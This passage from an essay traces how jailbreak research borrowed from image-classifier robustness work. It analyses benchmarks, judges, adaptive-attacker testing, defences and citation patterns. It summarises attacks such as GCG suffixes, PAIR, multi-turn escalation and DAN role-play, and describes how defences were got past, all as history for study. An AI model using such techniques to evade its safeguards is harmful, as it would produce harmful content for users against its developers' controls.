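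RobustBench had least to offer on scoring. A benchmark for image classifiers can compare each answer with the correct label, but a jailbreak benchmark needs a judge to decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 300 examples they had put together, using the majority view of three experts as the standard. Their chosen judge did best, agreeing with the experts 90.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% for HarmBench's judge and 56% for the keyword rule from the GCG paper. HarmBench's judge also did best on its own team's examples, where it agreed with people 93% of the time.

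Part of the reason may be that the two teams define success differently. HarmBench counts a real attempt at a harmful task even if the result is wrong, to measure willingness separately from ability. JailbreakBench requires specific details. GCG succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in 31.8% of HarmBench's tests and 3% of JailbreakBench's. The requests and settings also differed, so the judges can't account for the whole difference.

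### An attacker who knows the defence

The most important rule in this kind of testing is to test a defence against an adaptive attacker, one who knows how it works and designs an attack to beat it. For example, the perplexity filter stopped almost every ordinary GCG prompt, but when Jain and colleagues had GCG search for less surprising suffixes, the new ones nearly always got past the simple version of the filter. The version that checked short stretches of text still caught most of them.

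Image researchers learned this after their defences repeatedly failed. After beating the ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner showed with Anish Athalye in 2018 that several other defences seemed to work only because they spoiled the gradients that attackers relied on. Tramèr's 2020 paper, which Carlini co-wrote, broke 13 more published defences, even though their creators had tried to test them against adaptive attackers.

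The principle is much older than image classifiers. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, and computer security adopted the idea long ago. Image research passed the principle on and added practical knowledge of how to attack a machine-learning defence, along with a long record of what happens when people don't test defences this way.

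Jain and colleagues, Robey and colleagues and Chao and colleagues all cite Tramèr's paper, but its rule was hard to follow in practice. GCG needs gradients, and SmoothLLM's random changes and voting don't provide any, which can make the defence look stronger than it is. Robey and colleagues therefore attacked a stand-in that did have gradients, and found that the resulting suffixes were no better than ordinary ones. That was a reasonable test, but it covered only one family of attack. They also reported that SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of an attack based on random search to nearly zero. In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues reported that a related attack got past SmoothLLM on Vicuna 68% of the time, although nobody had adapted it to the defence. The two tests used different requests and judges, but the JailbreakBench result still suggests that SmoothLLM may be weaker than the other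 test indicated. Chao and colleagues say that unadapted attacks give only a lower bound on what an attacker might achieve.

Jain and colleagues think the rule can be too strict for chatbots, because companies keep their models secret and anyone who obtained one could retrain it to stop refusing, without needing a jailbreak. They propose assuming that the attacker has partial knowledge and a limited computing budget. This is sensible for judging everyday risk, but it makes a defence's reputation depend on attacks continuing to need a lot of computing. PAIR, an attack that needs far less computing than GCG, appeared a month after their paper.

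Anthropic followed much of the rule without citing anyone for it. Sharma and colleagues told the attackers how the system was designed and which of their answers had counted as successes, though the attackers couldn't see inside the classifiers. This was a bug bounty, a common practice in computer security, and the company HackerOne helped run it. Anthropic may therefore have taken the rule directly from computer security. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a successor system, again thanks HackerOne, along with British and American government institutes that attacked versions of that system.

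In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues applied the rule to 12 published defences for language models and got past most of them, although most of the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks. Carlini and Tramèr, who had helped establish the rule for images, co-wrote the paper.

Rando and colleagues, in their 2025 position paper, doubt that better testing will be enough. They argue that since their field moved to language models, its problems have become less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. With pictures, researchers could agree on the correct label and the largest permitted change, and then measure success exactly, but they still made slow progress. With a chatbot, there is no obvious limit on the input, and people disagree about which outputs are harmful. The tenfold gap between the two benchmarks' results for GCG on the same model supports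 this argument.

HarmBench's appendix lists many of the same differences but treats automated red-teaming as a distinct problem, whereas Rando and colleagues see a harder form of an old one. The disagreement is partly about how to classify the problem. A researcher who accepts HarmBench's description has less reason to cite image research, even when using rules taken from that research.

### Are these debts clearer than the attackers' debts?

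Jailbreak research borrows more clearly from image research in its evaluations than in its attack methods. The GCG and PAIR papers cite plenty of image research but attribute almost no component of their attacks to it. For JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues cited only two or three image works, but they used the code from one and took their central rule from another. In their papers on defences, Jain and colleagues and Robey and colleagues say plainly what they adapted from image research.

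A likely reason is that the rule about adaptive attackers isn't specific to images, so it could be applied to language models almost unchanged, while methods that search over images had to be rebuilt for text. Researchers also have more reason to cite a rule than a technique, because they need an authority to support the claim that other researchers' tests are inadequate, but don't need one to use a gradient. The difference in influence may therefore be somewhat smaller than the difference in citations.

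These defences and benchmarks also drew on work outside image research. The judges came from work on language models, HarmBench's definition of the task came partly from DeepMind's red-teaming paper, and Anthropic drew on the same paper to generate attacks for training. Red-teaming influenced the defences and benchmarks more clearly than the attacks.

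## Do authorship and later citations support the same account?

Authors choose their own references, so reference lists can leave out influences that the authors overlooked. Authorship and later citations offer two other ways to check the same accounts. If attack methods came from image research, some of the people who knew those methods probably moved into jailbreak research too. Later citations come from a period when jailbreak research has its own literature and many of its authors had no part in the early work.

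### Self-citation in the GCG paper

In the December 2023 version of the GCG paper, five of the 14 image works share an author with the paper itself:

- Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner wrote two of them in 2017, one on a strong attack against image classifiers and one on breaking ten detectors.
- Zico Kolter co-wrote the 2019 paper on randomised smoothing led by Jeremy Cohen.
- Matt Fredrikson co-wrote a 2016 paper on attacking neural networks led by Nicolas Papernot.
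- Fredrikson and Zifan Wang co-wrote a 2021 paper on training classifiers that provably resist small changes.

Of the other 35 references, only Carlini's 2023 work on attacking chatbots shares an author with the paper. Self-citations therefore make up 36% of the image references but only 3% of the rest. Removing all six self-citations would leave 43 references. Nine of these, or 21%, would be image research, down from 29%, while at least ten would cover text attacks and prompt search. The two fields are too close to rank in the full list, but text is slightly ahead once self-citations are removed.

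Dropping every self-citation would go too far, though, because people outside the GCG team also found some of the cited works useful. The GBDA team took its loss from one of Carlini and Wagner's papers, and SmoothLLM adapts randomised smoothing. The 2021 paper is a more doubtful case, because Zou and colleagues cite it as one of three state-of-the-art defences, two of which have a GCG author.

The list of authors also changed between versions. The first version, from July 2023, had four authors, and some later papers, such as *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), still cite it under those four names. Carlini and Milad Nasr joined for the revision. If the first version already cited the two papers by Carlini and Wagner, those papers weren't self-citations at the time, and only three of the 14 were.

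Self-citation complicates reference counts, but it also shows who had worked on what. Three of the original four authors (Kolter, Fredrikson and Wang) had already published on attacking or defending image classifiers. They knew from their own work how attacks and defences had fared there, which may be why the GCG paper draws on that history in discussing what will happen to language models.

However, none of the five self-citations appears in the section that explains the method. If the authors were biased towards their own field, they had some reason to trace the search to image research, but they traced it to AutoPrompt, which none of them had written. Crediting another field despite such a bias would be fairly convincing evidence, so the self-citations slightly strengthen the case that GCG's search came from natural language processing.

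### A thesis on robustness

Robey's (2024) University of Pennsylvania doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, is the clearest record of one person's move from images to jailbreaks. It begins with three chapters on adversarial examples, followed by four on data unlike a model's training data and three that present PAIR, SmoothLLM and JailbreakBench. The abstract describes all ten as work on the problem of designing algorithms with "desirable robustness properties".

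The early chapters use the standard setup from image research. In one test on small colour photographs, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range, which is the limit e in Mądry's version of the attack. In the jailbreak chapters, the attacker can write any prompt.

A whole research group made this move. Robey's supervisors, Hamed Hassani and George Pappas, co-wrote all three jailbreak papers with him and Eric Wong, who sat on his thesis committee. Kolter was also on the committee, which connects the group behind PAIR with the one behind GCG.

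The thesis is weaker evidence about methods. A doctoral thesis has to be coherent, so a student has good reason to present ten chapters as a single line of work. And of the three jailbreak projects, only SmoothLLM and JailbreakBench acknowledge drawing on image research. Researchers' backgrounds therefore aren't enough to show where a particular method came from.

### Who employed and paid the authors

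Affiliations and funding suggest ties to both the alignment community and image research. In the GCG paper, Wang's only affiliation is the Center for AI Safety, and Andy Zou lists both the center and Carnegie Mellon University. Wang had published on robust image classifiers two years earlier, and so belongs to both communities, which the rival accounts treat as separate.

Without the center's computing power, the paper might have been smaller or come out later. But that support isn't evidence that the alignment community contributed any ideas to the method.

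Zou and colleagues thank the American defence research agency DARPA, the research arms of the Air Force and the Army, and the National Science Foundation for funding. The award numbers suggest that the grants date from 2015 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the agencies can hardly have had jailbreaks in mind. This fits a group that already had funding for machine-learning security research and turned to a new target.

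Alignment researchers also carried methods from one project to another. Geoffrey Irving worked on both the 2019 paper on human preferences and DeepMind's red-teaming, and Ethan Perez worked on both that red-teaming and Anthropic's filters. In both cases, the later team credited a component to a colleague's earlier work. The GCG team could have credited its members' image papers in the same way but didn't.

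By 2024 it was hard to sort the authors into camps. Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson co-wrote the paper on circuit breakers, a defence that changes the model itself. Their co-authors included Maksym Andriushchenko, who also co-wrote JailbreakBench, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety.

### How far apart were the communities?

A joint paper such as GCG would be notable if robustness and alignment researchers had rarely worked together. The closest large study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), examines a different division. It covers coauthorship in AI safety and in AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased decisions.

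One study started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, papers that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. It classified authors the same way. Among people with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorships stayed within one community.

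That figure seems to leave out the mixed authors, who are 2,328 of the 4,564 people in the network. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay inside their own community. If there are 100 links between the two communities, those percentages imply about 277 links within safety (277/377) and about 214 within ethics (214/314). The share of all links that stay inside a community is then (277 + 214)/591, or 83.1%, which matches the published figure without counting any links to mixed authors. Pairing the pure authors at random would put about half the links inside a community, so the separation is real, but the published figure omits the people most likely to connect the two communities.

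Jailbreak research has many such people, so a study that excluded them would leave out much of what matters. Roytburg and Miller's categories also can't separate the two groups that compete for credit in the history of jailbreaks, because their description of the safety community includes work on robustness as well as on alignment and existential risk.

Roytburg and Miller's method could answer the question if a researcher classified authors by what they had published before 2022 and then counted the links between image robustness and alignment. The data would have to include preprints, which Roytburg and Miller left out, and papers from before 2020, when many image researchers became known.

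Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the safety and ethics communities. The figure was still 52.9% after they shuffled the labels at random, so most of the effect comes from how well connected these authors are, not from any special role as go-betweens. Carlini's prominence in the history of jailbreaks may likewise partly reflect a large number of papers and co-authors.

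### Two papers from 2026

Self-citation by the early teams can't skew a paper's reference list if none of their members helped write the paper. Two papers from 2026 have no authors from the GCG or PAIR teams. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys jailbreak attacks and defences. (The title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security.) *AMT-X* presents an attack that unfolds over a long conversation. In the table, the early image papers are those by Szegedy, Goodfellow, Mądry, and Carlini and Wagner.

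| Paper and date | All references | Early image papers | Red-teaming papers of 2022 | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, May 2026 | 109 | None | None | Cited |
| Shen and colleagues, July 2026 | 41 | None | DeepMind's and Anthropic's | Cited |

Two reference lists are too few to measure a trend, but they are consistent with some slightly older lists. The 2024 JailbreakBench paper and Anthropic's 2025 paper on filters don't cite the early image papers either. HarmBench, from early 2024, still cites a lot of image research, though mostly in an appendix.

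*AMT-X* cites red-teaming work as background. Shen and colleagues mention that Anthropic's team documented manual red-teaming at scale and that DeepMind's team automated prompt writing. Shen and colleagues cite Anthropic's paper again to justify how they phrase requests about weapons. They cite GCG for contrast, because it needs gradients and produces odd suffixes that filters catch easily. Xu and colleagues make more use of the GCG paper, since its keyword rule is one of the judges they test.

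We can't choose between the image and language accounts based on what recent authors leave out. If the missing image papers counted against the image account, the language account would fail too, because neither list includes HotFlip, the triggers paper or AutoPrompt, even though GCG's search certainly came from that line of work.

Both lists include very little old work. Only three of the survey's 109 references and two of the 41 in *AMT-X* date from 2021 or earlier, at least five years before 2026. In the GCG paper, 15 of the 49 references were at least five years old when it came out, dating from 2018 or earlier, and ten of those are about images. Jailbreak researchers now have so many recent papers to cite that they cite little older work of any kind.

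The image researchers themselves haven't dropped out. The survey cites jailbreak work by many of the people whose older papers are missing from it.

| Researchers | Earlier work on fooling or protecting classifiers | Later work that the survey cites |
|---|---|---|
| Blaine Nelson | The 2013 paper led by Battista Biggio | TAP |
| Patrick McDaniel and Somesh Jha | The 2016 paper led by Papernot, with Fredrikson | AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that explores jailbreak strategies by itself |
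| David Wagner | The two 2017 papers with Carlini | PAL, an attack that uses another model as a stand-in for the target |
| Florian Tramèr | A 2017 paper on why attacks transfer | JailbreakBench |
| Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson | The smoothing paper (Kolter); the 2016 and 2021 papers (Fredrikson) | GCG and circuit breakers |

Even Mądry is there, as one of many people who wrote OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model. Classifying the survey's references by author would put image research all over the list, even though a search by subject would find none of the early papers. Authors' names may also reveal little about a method. One of TAP's authors helped write a founding paper on adversarial examples, but TAP has a language model rewrite readable prompts, which has little in common with changing pixels.

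### Common knowledge or a change of subject?

Papers can also stop citing a source because its idea has become so familiar that people use it without knowing, or thinking to cite, where it came from. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation." For example, physicists who write about general relativity rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper. If the same thing has happened to image research, the missing citations are a sign of its influence.

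Counting citations alone can't reveal whether it has, because an irrelevant paper and a thoroughly absorbed one both end up with none. The test is whether authors name the idea. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, applied it to the full text of hundreds of thousands of physics papers. Their program looked for phrases that nearly always point to one topic. "Quantum discord" qualified because 1,916 of its 1,919 uses belonged to the same topic, whereas "quantum mechanics" is too general to point to particular papers. For each topic, they then estimated

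p = (papers that name the idea and cite its source) / (papers that name the idea).

If 200 papers name an idea and 120 of them cite its source, the share that cite it, p, is 0.6. The other 80 contain what Meng and colleagues call hidden citations, which they found for 343 topics in physics. On average, p fell by about 20% in the 20 years after the source appeared. It was also lower for ideas that papers mentioned more often, but was almost unrelated to how often the source was cited. Researchers seem to feel less need to cite the source of an idea when it is widely discussed.

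The result depends on what counts as a missing citation. McCain (2012), in *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation*, studied 1,040 articles that used the term "evolutionarily stable strategy", an idea associated with the biologist John Maynard Smith. The share that cited none of his relevant works peaked at 62% in 2002. When she looked at the sentences that used the term and excluded articles that cited somebody else for the idea, the share was lower and showed no clear pattern over time.

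The survey by Xu and colleagues contains both kinds of omission. They define several measures of transfer, including an attack's success rate on a new model divided by its rate on the original one, but cite nobody for the idea that attacks transfer. They do cite old work for two other measures, which they credit to a 1971 paper on agreement between raters and a study of concentration in the steel industry. They also list adversarial training among the defences against jailbreaks, but cite OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which isn't about training a model on attacks. Either the citation is a slip or the term has lost its original meaning. Both omissions fit Merton's description quite well.

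*AMT-X* doesn't fit that account. The attack leads a chatbot step by step through a conversation, and Shen and colleagues explain its success with a 1966 psychology experiment on getting people to agree to a large request by starting with a small one. Neither the attack nor the explanation needs image research, so the absence of image papers reflects a change of subject. The survey shows the same change on a larger scale. Of the 34 attacks it compares, only six need full access to the target model's internals, as GCG does. The rest have less use for the gradient methods that image researchers developed.

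The speed of the decline also suggests that obliteration is only part of the explanation. The GCG paper has 14 references to image research, but three years later neither 2026 list includes any of the early image papers. In physics, p fell by only a fifth in 20 years. Machine learning moves faster than physics, but probably not by that much, so new subjects and new authors explain the drop more easily.

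Hidden citations also appeared before the decline. The GCG paper cited no source for its claim about transfer between a model and its imitation, and Carlini and colleagues cited none for their remark about the standard methodology for images. Both teams knew image research thoroughly and left out a source where the point seemed too familiar to need one. Later authors may never have read the papers, so a missing citation alone doesn't show how well someone knows the field.

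Meng and colleagues found another pattern in physics that is harder to use here. For most of the topics they examined closely, about 60% of hidden citations came with a reference to another paper that did cite the original source, so credit still reached the source in two steps. This was informative because a randomly chosen reference hardly ever led back to the source. Both 2026 papers are also two steps from image research, because they cite GCG and the GCG paper cites Szegedy, Goodfellow and Mądry. But so many jailbreak papers cite GCG that this route exists whether or not an author uses anything from image research, as *AMT-X* shows.

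The survey uses the term "red-teaming" throughout without citing DeepMind's or Anthropic's 2022 paper, but this isn't clearly a hidden citation of either. The term came from the military, and much of the practice came from research on dialogue safety, so the term doesn't identify those two papers in the way that "quantum discord" identifies its source.

Chatbot users may lose the most credit as the literature grows. The survey cites *Do Anything Now* for DAN, the role-play prompt from Reddit, and dates the prompt to 2024 instead of 2022. It doesn't exclude informal sources, since it also cites Zvi Mowshowitz's 2022 post about jailbreaking ChatGPT. Researchers who read *Do Anything Now* will find the Reddit users described there, but those who only count references will credit the attack to a computer security conference paper.
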